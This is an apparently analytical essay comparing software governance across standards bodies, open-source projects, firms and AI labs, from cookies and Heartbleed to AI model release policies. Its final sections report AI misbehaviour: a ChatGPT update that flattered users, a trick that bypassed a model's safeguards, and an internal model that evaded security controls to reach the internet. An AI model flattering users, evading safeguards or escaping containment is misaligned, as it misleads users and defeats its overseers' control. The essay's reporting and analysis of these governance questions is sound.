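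The IETF began work on a standard way for websites to recognise a browser from one page request to the next. It started from a proposal by David Kristol under which a browser would forget everything at the end of a session, but changed to Netscape's cookie design because browsers everywhere already used it. The group then worried about third-party cookies. A web page can include parts from other sites, such as an advertisement, and the company that supplies the advertisement can set a cookie too. The advertising firm DoubleClick did this on the sites of ESPN and the *New York Times*, so it could recognise the same browser on both and record what its owner read.

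The IETF's 1997 cookie standard and its 2000 replacement required browsers to refuse third-party cookies unless the user chose otherwise. Montulli co-authored both, yet Netscape and Microsoft kept accepting these cookies by default. Politicians had slightly more success. After hearings at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, Netscape added a warning and then a setting to refuse third-party cookies. In 2011 the IETF published a new standard that described what browsers did in practice and let each browser maker set its own third-party policy.

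Browser makers treated third-party cookies differently. Apple's Safari restricted them from its first version in 2003 and blocked them all in 2020. In 2013 Jonathan Mayer, a graduate student at Stanford, wrote a similar restriction for Firefox. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, merged it into test versions, but Mayer had no say over its release, and Mozilla held it back after advertisers protested. Firefox did not begin to block cookies from known trackers by default until 2019, and it began to keep each site's cookies separate in 2022.

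Google announced in January 2020 that it would remove third-party cookies from Chrome, the most widely used browser, within two years. Advertising companies complained to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that Google would still know a great deal about its own users, while its rivals would lose their main source of data. In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding promises from Google. One was not to remove the cookies until the CMA's competition concerns were settled, which gave the CMA a power over a browser release that the IETF never had.

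Google postponed the removal several times. It blocked the cookies for 1 per cent of Chrome users in January 2024, then announced in July that it would keep them and ask users to choose. Britain's data protection regulator, which had wanted the cookies removed, said it was disappointed, and a W3C committee repeated that they had to be removed. In April 2025 Google also dropped the plan to ask users, leaving the choice in Chrome's existing settings. The CMA released Google from its promises that October because there was no longer a removal to supervise, and Google retired most of the technology it had built to replace the cookies.

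The IETF chose the more private default in the 1990s, but it took effect only where a browser maker wanted it. Apple earns most of its money from devices and Google from advertising, so the outcome fits Kesan and Shah's view that profit guides firms. The CMA's involvement complicates this explanation, because nobody can say whether Google would have carried out its plan without the regulator's conditions, and two public bodies in the same country were pressing Google in opposite directions.

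### The University of Minnesota and Linux

Unlike Google, which had to satisfy outside regulators, researchers at the University of Minnesota relied on their own institution's approval. In 2020 Qiushi Wu, a doctoral student, and Wu's supervisor, Kangjie Lu, sent Linux maintainers a few deliberately faulty patches to see whether reviewers would notice. They told the maintainers about the experiment only afterwards. They say they stepped in before anyone could merge a faulty patch, and none is known to have reached the kernel.

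American universities have review boards that approve research on people. Wu and Lu did not consult theirs beforehand, because they thought they were studying a process, not people. When others criticised the study, Wu and Lu applied to the board, which decided that it did not count as research on human subjects. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted their paper.

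The maintainers objected that they had spent time, without their consent, reviewing patches that the senders knew were bad. In April 2021 another student in Lu's group sent patches that Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, believed were a second experiment. The student denied it. Kroah-Hartman announced that he would reject all contributions from the university and proposed removing its earlier ones. The university's computer science department suspended the research, and within a week the authors had apologised and withdrawn the paper.

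The researchers' best defence is that people behave differently when they know they are being tested. In firms, a senior manager can authorise a security test without telling the staff. Linux has no obvious equivalent. Torvalds can refuse a patch, but most maintainers work for other companies, and he probably could not volunteer them for an experiment. The university board has no authority over them. It had answered a question about American research regulations, and the researchers cited that answer when people asked why nobody had sought their consent.

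The kernel's documentation now has guidelines for researchers. They can study public messages and code without permission, but they need explicit agreement from each developer they want to experiment on. This makes secret tests of reviewers practically impossible, which is a loss because the maintainers would presumably like to know how much they miss. The conference introduced a separate ethics review for later papers.

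### Do several reviews add up?

If three reviewers work independently and each misses a given fault half the time, all three will miss it one time in eight. Sending code through several institutions gives this protection only if all of them look where the fault is. The missing length check that caused Heartbleed was reviewed once, on New Year's Eve. The IETF's reviewers read a specification that did not contain the fault, the examiners read a thesis after the release, and the firms received a finished library.

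The institutions were not independent either, because Seggelmann wrote the code and the thesis and co-wrote the standard. Someone else working from the published standard might have noticed the rule that Seggelmann forgot, but this is uncertain because a separate library, GnuTLS, had a similar mistake. In a message quoted by Dettman in *Incorrect SSL heartbeat bounds checking (not exploitable)*, Frank Li reported that GnuTLS also failed to compare the stated length with the real one. By luck or better design, an attacker could not use the mistake there to read memory.

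The IETF's condition for its highest grade, two independent programs that work together, might therefore have missed the bug too. Two programs can work together without a length check as long as every message states its length correctly. The bug shows up only when a message misstates its length. Five days after the announcement, Mike Bland wrote a test that sends such a message, and Laurie added it to OpenSSL in *Merge branch 'mbland-heartbeat-test-1.0.2' into OpenSSL_1_0_2-stable*. If the IETF had published a test like this with the standard, as W3C's groups do for browsers, both libraries and every firm that used them could have run it in 2012.

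A second look at the same code seems to help. Google and Codenomicon independently found Heartbleed within two weeks of each other. Both employed people to look for such faults, and any large firm that shipped OpenSSL could have done the same two years earlier. But a firm that audits a shared library pays the whole cost while its competitors benefit for free, so each firm has a reason to wait for another to do it.

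After the row over the University of Minnesota, volunteers re-examined 435 patches that people there had contributed to Linux over the years, nearly all in good faith. They judged 349 correct, but 39 were wrong and still needed repair, though maintainers had accepted them. Later changes had already fixed another 25. The volunteers had no better tools than the original reviewers, but they no longer trusted patches from the university.

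## Do these differences show in the quality and speed of the work?

The volunteers who re-examined the University of Minnesota's patches could do so because the Linux code is public. Supporters of open source have long argued that public code makes for better software. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), the programmer and essayist Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," which he named Linus's Law after Torvalds. He meant that if enough people look at a program, the cause of each bug should eventually be obvious to one of them.

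### From readers to repairs

The argument holds only if people can read the code, some of them do, those readers know enough to recognise a fault, and whoever controls the release acts on what they report.

Anyone may read an open-source program's code, while firms usually keep their code closed. But Microsoft has given research institutions much of the Windows kernel's source code, and outsiders find many faults without seeing any source, as Beaumont did with Recall.

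It is more doubtful that people read the code. Perhaps two people had studied the code that contained Heartbleed before OpenSSL released it. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) measured how long security flaws in open-source packages lasted, from the first release with the flaw to the first release without it. The average ranged from 847 to 1,473 days, depending on the collection of packages, while Heartbleed lasted about 750 days. Some of that time may come after somebody reports the flaw, but two to four years is a long time for a flaw to stay in public code.

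Most people who find bugs in open-source software probably find them by using it. In *A Case Study of Open Source Software Development* (2000), Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb examined the Apache web server's mailing lists, change records and bug reports from its first few years. Nearly all the people who reported problems were users, and only three of the fifteen most frequent reporters were core developers. Commercial programs often have many users too, but open-source users who can read the code may report the faulty line and not just the symptom, which Raymond thought saved developers a lot of time.

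Open-source projects have traditionally broadcast patches to a mailing list and let people choose what to review, so more people can see a patch than are competent to judge it. Rigby and Storey (2011), in *Understanding Broadcast Based Peer Review in Open Source Software Projects*, studied how developers find the patches they are competent to review. They found it surprising that the method works so well, since one might expect patches to go unread or uninformed people to stall the discussion.

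Even so, a small group does most of the work. Apache's fifteen core developers, who wrote most of its new features, also made 66 per cent of the changes that fixed a reported problem. *Three Unexpected Results in Empirical Open-Source Software Engineering*, a Microsoft blog post about a talk, treats core developers' dominance in bug fixing as evidence against Linus's Law. Microsoft had a commercial interest in that conclusion, which goes too far. Raymond's essay credits Torvalds with the remark that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands it, so the law can hold even if outsiders fix very little. Outsiders made about a third of the fixes at Apache, which is a substantial share.

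The last assumption, that someone acts on the reports, depends most directly on who has authority over the code. Only 591 of Apache's 3,975 reports led to a change. Many of the others were mistaken or described problems the developers had already solved, but the developers also disliked the reporting system, and few of them monitored it. One or two volunteers sorted the reports and forwarded those that seemed critical. The developers paid the most attention to problems raised on their own mailing list.

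### Apache against commercial products

Mockus and colleagues also compared Apache's defects with those of commercial telecommunications products. They counted only reported problems that led to a code change, and divided the total by the number of lines programmers had added. They did this in two ways because firms test a finished product before customers see it, and Apache had no such stage.

| Defects per 1,000 lines added | Apache | Commercial products |
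|---|---|---|
| Reported after release | 2.64 | 0.1 to 0.7 (four products) |
| Found at any time after the programmers had finished and tested each feature | 2.64 | 5.7 to 6.9 (three products) |

For every 10,000 lines of added code, Apache's users found about 26 defects and the firms' customers found between one and seven. But the firms' own testers and customers together found around 60. Counting defects per change gives the same pattern.

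Apache's users received code with more faults than the firms' customers did. It is harder to say whether Apache's programmers made fewer mistakes. The researchers suggest that they may have, or that they may have reviewed one another's work better. But nobody systematically searched Apache for faults, as a testing department does, so some of its bugs may have stayed hidden. On the other hand, Apache was used far more heavily, and more users run into more bugs. One of the researchers, Roy Fielding, was also a core Apache developer. The researchers warned readers not to attribute all the differences to how the products were developed.

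Other researchers have sometimes confused the two comparisons. *Impact of Installation Counts on Perceived Quality* (2011), a study of Debian packages, cites the group's later work as finding fewer reported defects in Apache and Mozilla than in closed software. For Apache, the second row of the table supports that claim, but the first contradicts it.

In later work, from 2002, the group tested its ideas on Mozilla, the browser project that Netscape had opened to volunteers. The researchers had predicted that a core of no more than 10 to 15 people would write most of any open-source program. Mozilla's core groups were about twice that size, and the project had owners for each part of the code and compulsory reviews. The researchers concluded that informal coordination works only for small teams. Mozilla was an open-source project that used a firm's methods, so it is awkward to treat "open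 source" as a single way of working.

### Who repairs faster?

Kesan and Shah found that the four types of institution took similar times to produce a first version. Repair times are easier to compare because problem reports and fixes are both dated. Half of the problem reports about Apache were closed within a day, three-quarters within 42 days and 90 per cent within 140 days. The priority the reporter assigned made no difference. Reports about parts of the server that nearly every website used were closed sooner than those about optional features, so the developers seem to have set their own priorities.

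Google's Project Zero team reports security flaws to software makers and gives every maker the same 90 days to fix them. In 2022 it published figures for the flaws it had reported from 2019 to 2021. On average, Linux developers fixed them in 25 days, Google in 44, Apple in 69 and Microsoft in 83. Because one team found all the flaws and set the same deadline, two of the usual objections to comparing firms with open-source projects don't apply. But the Linux figure is based on only 25 flaws, and a kernel fix has to pass through Debian or another distribution before it reaches most machines, while Microsoft sends its fixes straight to customers.

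Linux is also among the best-staffed open-source projects in the world. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) studied the other extreme, flaws that took unusually long to go from report to repair to public warning. In six cases the public learned of the flaw an average of 125 days before a fix existed, and the developers took an average of 708 days from the report to the fix. In another 21 cases the fix was public for an average of 962 days before anyone announced the flaw. During that time an attacker could work out the flaw from the change, while users had no particular reason to update.

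The researchers chose these cases because they were slow, so they can't show how common such delays are. But they show that repair times vary far more within open source than between Linux and Microsoft. They also show a drawback of publishing code that Raymond's sentence leaves out, which is that some of the people who read it are attackers.

### Four kernels

In *A Tale of Four Kernels* (2008), Spinellis compared the code of two kernels from open-source projects, Linux and FreeBSD, with that of two from firms, Solaris and Windows. Sun had developed Solaris by a formal process and only recently published its code. For Windows, he used the part of the kernel that Microsoft gave to researchers. The code ranged from 0.8 million lines for the Windows portion to 4.2 million for Linux. Spinellis took nearly fifty measurements of each kernel, such as the length of functions, the share of duplicated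 code and the number of comments, and marked where one did clearly better or worse than the others. He chose the measurements before he saw any results, to avoid picking ones that favoured one side.

No kernel was clearly better than the others. Solaris and Windows had slightly more good marks than bad ones, but Windows also had the most bad marks. Linux did well on the structure of its code and badly on consistency of style, and Windows was roughly the opposite. Spinellis guessed that Linux had brilliant programmers who didn't have to tidy up their code, and that Microsoft's managers looked after the details but gave programmers less freedom. He concluded that what a kernel has to do shapes its code, and that the way people organise the work has a marginal influence, "if any".

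That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. All four kernels had succeeded, so an organisation whose methods produced unusable code could not have appeared in the sample. Spinellis measured how easy the code looked to maintain and to move to other machines, but did not measure crashes or security flaws. He acknowledged that nobody had validated many of the measurements and that he had used his own judgement to award the marks. He was a FreeBSD developer and had been a guest at academic events that Microsoft sponsored, so he had ties to both an open-source project and a proprietary software firm.

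The comments in the Windows code had far fewer spelling mistakes than those in the other kernels Spinellis compared, because Microsoft had run a spell-checker over them before giving the code to outsiders. Some of what he measured may therefore reflect how Microsoft prepared the code for release.

### Reviewing code in much the same way

Firms and open-source projects have also come to review changes in similar ways. In 2013, Peter Rigby and Christian Bird compared projects at Microsoft, AMD and Google with six open-source projects, including Apache and Linux. They also had records of an older method, formal inspection, from the telecommunications company Lucent in the 1990s, where programmers prepared a large piece of finished work and appointed inspectors met to go through it. In *Modern Code Review* (2018), Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues compared Rigby and Bird's results with their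 own from Google.

| Median review | Lines changed | Time taken | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent, formal inspection | 263 | 10 days | Set in advance |
| Six open-source projects | 11 to 32 | A few hours to a day | 2 |
| AMD | 44 | 17.5 hours | 2 |
| Android and Chrome OS, led by Google | 44 and 78 | 20.8 and 15.7 hours | 2 |
| Bing, Office and SQL Server at Microsoft | Between 44 and 263 | 14.7 to 19.8 hours | 2 |
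| Google's main code | 24 | Under 4 hours | 1 |

Rigby and Bird reasoned that if very different organisations had arrived at the same habits separately, the habits were probably good. But some of the convergence may be copying, because the organisations were not entirely separate. Google's engineers wrote Gerrit, the review tool for Android, to bring their internal practice to an open-source project, and programmers take their habits with them when they change jobs.

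The comparison also leaves out patches that nobody answered. Rigby and Bird counted a review only if somebody other than the author took part, and they mention that open-source projects ignore many contributions. Answered patches may take equally long at Microsoft and in Linux, but a stranger's patch to Linux may get no reply at all. The stranger can only send it again, whereas an employee can usually ask a manager to find a reviewer.

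Similar review habits did not prove equally good at finding bugs. None of the modern projects kept a reliable count of the defects that reviewers found, so Rigby and Bird used the number of comments as an upper limit. The median review at Microsoft had three or four comments. Inspections at Lucent had found a median of three real defects, and Rigby and Bird thought that modern review did comparably well. This comparison favors modern review, since many comments are questions or concern style, and the median Microsoft review had no discussion that anyone marked as resolved.

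Sadowski and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, give more reason for doubt. They analysed about nine million changes from 2014 to 2016, interviewed 12 employees and surveyed 44 programmers about a change they had just had reviewed. All 44 valued code review at Google in general, but only two said that the comments on that change had found a bug. An early employee who had introduced reviews said their main purpose was to make programmers write code that others could understand. Google also requires approval from someone who owns that part of the code, and a tool suggests reviewers who have recently worked on the same files. Google's rules therefore provide competent reviewers, whereas an open-source project has to rely on them coming forward.

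Rigby and Bird found that a third or fourth reviewer added few comments. At Google, more reviewers produced more comments, but fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer. Hardly any firms or projects try to improve code simply by adding reviewers, and neither result supports the idea that this works.

### When models write and read the code

These figures describe code that people wrote. A programmer at Google spent about three hours a week on reviews. If the number of changes rises by half, as it did at Meta before RADAR, and review hours stay the same, each change gets a third less review time.

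Miku Watanabe and colleagues (2025) examined 567 patches written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and sent to 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 84 per cent of them, against 91 per cent of a comparison group written without the tool. Slightly more than half of the merged patches needed no further changes. The agents of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the gap may have closed. The researchers could find only patches whose senders had mentioned using the tool, and many people don't mention it, as Linux developers argued when they debated the "Assisted-by" tag. Merge rates also don't measure whether code is sound, because maintainers can approve flawed code, as happened with OpenSSL.

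AI probably affects Raymond's argument more by reading code than by writing it. Models can read every line of a public program, including the dull parts that people tend to neglect, like the one that contained Heartbleed. The shortage is then of people to act on the reports, as it has been at curl. A firm can run the same models on its closed code, so open source keeps an advantage only if outsiders look when the owner would not. Readers who all use the same two or three models may also miss the same faults, so having many of them would help less than their number suggests.

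### Separating the institution from everything else

Most of these comparisons set a few famous programs side by side, and the programs differ in much more than who controls them. Size alone can reverse the result. Coverity, which sells code-scanning tools, reported almost identical defect rates for open-source and commercial programs in 2012, at 0.69 and 0.68 per thousand lines. Among programs of half a million to a million lines, the open-source ones had fewer than half as many defects per line, but above a million lines they had slightly more.

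Flaws tend to have longer lifespans in older collections of packages, even if the maintainers are no less careful, because a flaw can't have lasted ten years in a three-year-old program. A well-funded volunteer project has a much better chance of finding a bug than a poor one, though both have the same kind of authority over their code. OpenSSL had almost no money before Heartbleed, while many Linux developers are paid by large firms.

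The number of users is the most misleading of these differences because it affects how many bugs people report. *Impact of Installation Counts on Perceived Quality* argues that a package's popularity limits how many defects people report in it. An earlier group had suspected a link between popularity and defects but could not find it in their data. If the paper is right, a program with no reported bugs may be excellent or may have no users. Firms make quality harder to compare by keeping their lists of known bugs private, though the total for Windows 2000 leaked.

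A better design would follow one program while its institution changes, and Solaris is a rare example. Sun published most of its source code in 2005. After Oracle bought Sun in 2010, it closed development again, while a group of outside developers continued the published version as illumos. Researchers could compare how long each side took to find and repair the faults both had inherited, though they would have to account for Oracle having far more money. Simcoe's study of delay at the IETF handled a similar problem by comparing documents from the same working groups.

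An experiment would be more convincing still. Researchers could recruit firms, university laboratories and open-source projects of similar size, and get every reviewer to agree to receive a few faulty patches at unknown times over the next year. They would send everyone the same faults, record how many the reviewers caught and how quickly, and remove the rest before the code was released. The reviewers would be more alert than usual, but presumably to a similar degree everywhere, and their consent would meet the objection that Linux maintainers raised against the University of Minnesota. Finding volunteers would be harder. A firm with careless reviewers would have good reason to decline, and so would an exhausted maintainer like Collin, who could not spare the time.

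## Who decides about AI frameworks and AI models?

The main tools for building AI systems are deep learning frameworks, libraries that do the arithmetic of training and running a model. Most are open-source projects that firms started. Google published TensorFlow in 2015, the Chinese search company Baidu published Paddle in 2016, and Facebook, now Meta, published PyTorch in 2017. Anyone can read their code and send a patch, so a fix like Nadia's would take much the same route as in other open-source projects.

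Qiu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *From Collaboration to Regulation*, collected 109 documents from these three projects, such as contribution guides and governance files. They sorted the rules in them using a scheme that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom developed to study how groups manage shared resources. It distinguishes seven types of rule, including rules about who holds a position, what that person may do and what a contribution has to look like. They found 17 recurring themes, then traced them through more than 1,700 recorded changes to see when each first appeared.

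All three projects have rules on how to submit code and when it is acceptable. Their rules on who holds which role, and how people get it, vary much more. The rules on code generally came early and changed often, while many of the rules on roles came later and then changed little. One would expect this of projects that began inside firms, because people don't need written rules to know who is in charge while everybody with authority works for the same company. The study can't confirm this explanation, because a document's history shows when somebody wrote a rule down, not when people began to follow it.

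### What Meta gave away

In September 2022 Meta handed PyTorch to a new PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on its board. The foundation took over the name, budget and events, but not the decisions about code. Maintainers look after individual modules, a smaller group of core maintainers can overrule them, and a lead core maintainer settles any remaining disputes. Maintainers hold these positions as individuals, so a firm can't buy one by joining the board, and a maintainer who changes jobs can keep the post.

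The handover therefore did not immediately change who decided what to merge and release, and most of those people worked for Meta. Python goes further by limiting each employer to two steering council members. The change still mattered, because Meta could no longer put future versions under a restrictive licence on its own, as the owners of Redis did in 2024. To do so now, it would have to persuade a board that includes its rivals, or start a fork under another name.

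### Why weights are harder to govern than code

People write an AI framework's code, but nobody writes the weights of a model trained with it, so nobody can review them line by line. Training adjusts these billions of numbers until the model's output is close enough to what the trainers want. A careful reviewer could have noticed the missing length check in OpenSSL's heartbeat code, but no single weight corresponds to a missing check. Testers instead give the model tasks and judge the results, which reveals only the faults they think to look for. The usual fix is more training, which can change behaviour that was fine before.

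In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and praised their bad ideas. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its measurements and a trial with a small share of users looked good. It withdrew the update within days and admitted that it should have paid more attention to the testers. It could do so because the model ran on OpenAI's own machines, just as Okta's login service ran on Okta's.

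A firm can't withdraw a model's weights once it has published them. Old copies of ordinary software also survive, but most people running a faulty password library want the corrected version. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack prefers the uncorrected model, and can often remove its safeguards with a little extra training. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted them on a public forum, and Meta could not get them back through takedown requests.

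Outside critics also get involved later with AI models than with other code. Outsiders can object to a Linux kernel patch before Torvalds merges it, or to an internet standard while it is still a draft. Firms train models in private, even those they plan to publish, so most critics first see a model when it is finished and can hope to influence only the next one. Firms do give some government institutes and hired testers earlier access, usually on the firms' terms.

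### GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 to give critics more time. The full model had 1.5 billion weights and could write plausible paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. When it announced GPT-2 in February, it published only a version less than a tenth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers had complained that they could not check OpenAI's results, and some thought the talk of danger was publicity.

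OpenAI was already losing control of the timetable. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size copy of GPT-2, trained with about 50,000 dollars' worth of free computing from Google. Earlier that summer Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also made a copy and planned to publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. None of the three needed OpenAI's permission. A staged release works only while nobody else can build the same model, though the models that firms now worry about cost far more to copy than GPT-2 did.

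### Who approves a release at four firms

The leading AI firms have since published safety policies that describe which dangers they test for and who makes decisions based on the results. Most firms call their policy a "framework", a different use of the word from software frameworks such as PyTorch. The policies add a layer to the go/no-go decisions made for ordinary software, and they differ mainly in how clearly they name somebody who can overrule management.

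| Firm and policy | Who assesses the risk | Who approves | Who may overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | The chief executive or a delegate | The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2025 versions) | Staff, under a Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive and that officer | The board can replace the chief executive, but has no explicit role in each release |
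| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Staff, who write a case that the model is safe enough | Internal governance councils | Not specified |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers if needed | A leadership team | Not specified |

OpenAI has the clearest outside check. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) traces it to an agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns only 26 per cent of the company but appoints and removes all its directors. The foundation's safety committee can stop a model even if it meets OpenAI's own thresholds. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it's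 hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, sit only on that board, though Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

OpenAI's policy also lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so its standard for release depends partly on what its least careful competitors do.

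At Anthropic, a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, appoints four of the seven directors. The founders control the general shareholder votes that choose the other three. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus that would send a dangerous release to the board. The firm can also change its own policy, and in February 2026 it dropped a promise to stop training stronger models whenever its safeguards were not ready.

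Google DeepMind and Meta assign release decisions to internal bodies but say little about what happens if those bodies disagree with company leaders. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of shareholder votes, so he would probably prevail.

The one severe test of these powers came on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Open-source developers who disagree with their leaders can fork the code. OpenAI's employees could not take the model weights, but the company risked losing nearly everyone who knew how to make new ones. The episode shows that a board needs the support of its staff.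 It does not show that a board would lose a dispute over a dangerous model, because an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to worries about safety.

Firms can also skip their own procedures. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board that was supposed to approve major releases, but in late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with users in India without waiting for the board's approval. The public learned of this in 2024 from a former OpenAI employee.

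### Models from universities and non-profit institutes

Outside the firms, the people who train a model or the institute that pays them usually decide whether to publish it. Leahy, who had held back his copy of GPT-2, later helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that published several large models from 2021. The group argued that safety researchers needed models whose internals they could study, and that firms would not give them such models.

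BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, published BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, in July 2022. The French state provided the computer, and the company Hugging Face coordinated the work. Volunteers in working groups decided matters such as which training data to use. BigScience published the weights under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses. The licence gives the owners grounds to sue anyone they can identify who breaks its terms, but it does not stop the model from working.

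The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit organisation in Seattle, has published the weights, training data and code of its OLMo models since 2024. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre did the same with Apertus in September 2025. They tried to exclude pages from websites that had refused to let AI firms use their text. Critics can trace faults in these models back to the training data, and hardly any firm allows this for its own models.

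University researchers may still depend on a firm. In March 2023 a group at Stanford made a model called Alpaca by further training Meta's LLaMA for a few hundred dollars. The group published its method and data but held back the weights while it asked Meta for guidance. It also took down its public demo after about a week because of the cost and inadequate safety filters. The researchers made both decisions themselves. Universities wrote their software ownership rules for programs and inventions, and it is unclear whether anyone can own the copyright in weights, which no person wrote.

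Non-profit groups have so far had an easier decision than firms because stronger models were usually already available. Withholding OLMo, for example, would have done little to hinder criminals. That reasoning becomes weaker as models improve, since a non-profit institute that publishes a dangerous model would be no better able to recall it than Meta was.

### The American testing framework

On 12 June 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models on sale. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reported that the models had been out for only three days. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both for every customer. The government was concerned about a trick that bypassed the models' safeguards and let people use them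 to search software for security holes. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that rival models had it too, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *US government forces Anthropic to pull its advanced AI models*. Hale (2026), in *'Way out of line'*, reported a lawsuit against the government over the restriction less than two weeks later. The shutdown was temporary, and Anthropic was selling a newer Fable model by November.

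The government used export controls, as it had against Bernstein's encryption program in the 1990s. This time it acted after the release, which was possible only because Anthropic had kept the weights private. A similar order about a model with published weights would have stopped only the publisher.

In the same month President Trump signed an executive order that asks AI companies to show the government powerful new models before they release them. On 3 August an official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework for testing these models and would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official would not describe the contents. A few days later, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details remained confidential.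 On 10 September CBS News found that the White House had still not published the framework.

Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. He wrote that in October the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped firms from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute tests American models before release.

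Whether this amounts to licensing depends on what happens to a firm that refuses. A licensing authority can forbid a release, while under a voluntary framework the firm may go ahead. But the government had shown in June that it could shut down a model it thought dangerous, so a company with billions of dollars at stake would take a serious risk by launching without asking. Still, an ordinary licence comes with published conditions and a right of appeal, so an applicant knows what to prove and a court can check whether officials applied the conditions fairly. The appeals court that sided with Bernstein found that the encryption rules lacked such safeguards, and outsiders can't tell whether the testing framework has them.

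Since January 2026 a California law has required the largest developers to publish a safety policy and report serious incidents. The state can fine those that do not, but it can't block a release. The European Commission gained stronger powers on 2 August 2026. It can order a firm to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market or recall it, though it is unclear how a file could be recalled.

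### A standards body of three companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to create their own body to set safety standards, without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to people familiar with the plan cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

The three AI firms' plan for a safety standard resembles the beginnings of PICS, which firms also developed in a hurry with a law on the way. Kesan and Shah argued that PICS declined because its intended users had no part in writing it. The AI standard would have the opposite weakness, because the firms writing it would also be the ones that have to obey it. Its success would depend largely on whether critics can join, whether the body has to answer their objections and whether anybody checks that the members comply.

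A small group could agree quickly, although Simcoe found that IETF committees slowed down when their members had competing commercial interests, and few committees have had more money at stake than this one would. Still, all three firms have reason to prefer a standard of their own to one that a legislature writes. Competition law may also limit what they can agree on, because rivals who jointly hold back products can look like a cartel even if their motive is safety.

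### Models that stay inside

A model can matter a great deal before its release. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model got past security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both firms had models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests had shown that these were hard to contain or control. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

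Employees were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. Withholding an ordinary software library prevents it from leaking anyone's password, but an AI model that works as an agent inside the firm, writing code and running experiments, can do harm there and help build a stronger successor. Anthropic said in response to Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

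Six days later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay announcing two decisions. Some headlines treated them as one, but Constantin (2026) distinguishes them in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. It had also postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November to January, to allow time to protect the weights better and improve the models' behaviour. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then.

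The pause in releases does not stop Anthropic from using new models itself, so Amodei added a rule for internal use. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making later models more capable. He presented this as an experiment. He also said that no security incident had prompted the delay in training, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, some of them senior, to safety and security work.

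Anthropic's management decides when this ends. No outsider has to agree that the classifiers are good enough, and the company has not said publicly what result it would accept.

### Should the firms decide?

Amodei makes the best-known argument for having a cautious firm at the front of the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that a leading firm with good practices can get other firms to improve theirs, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice.

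There is some evidence that one firm's commitments can influence another's. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's reply that this was a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same. Altman also wrote that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of AI for weeks, so Anthropic may only have sped up OpenAI's decision.

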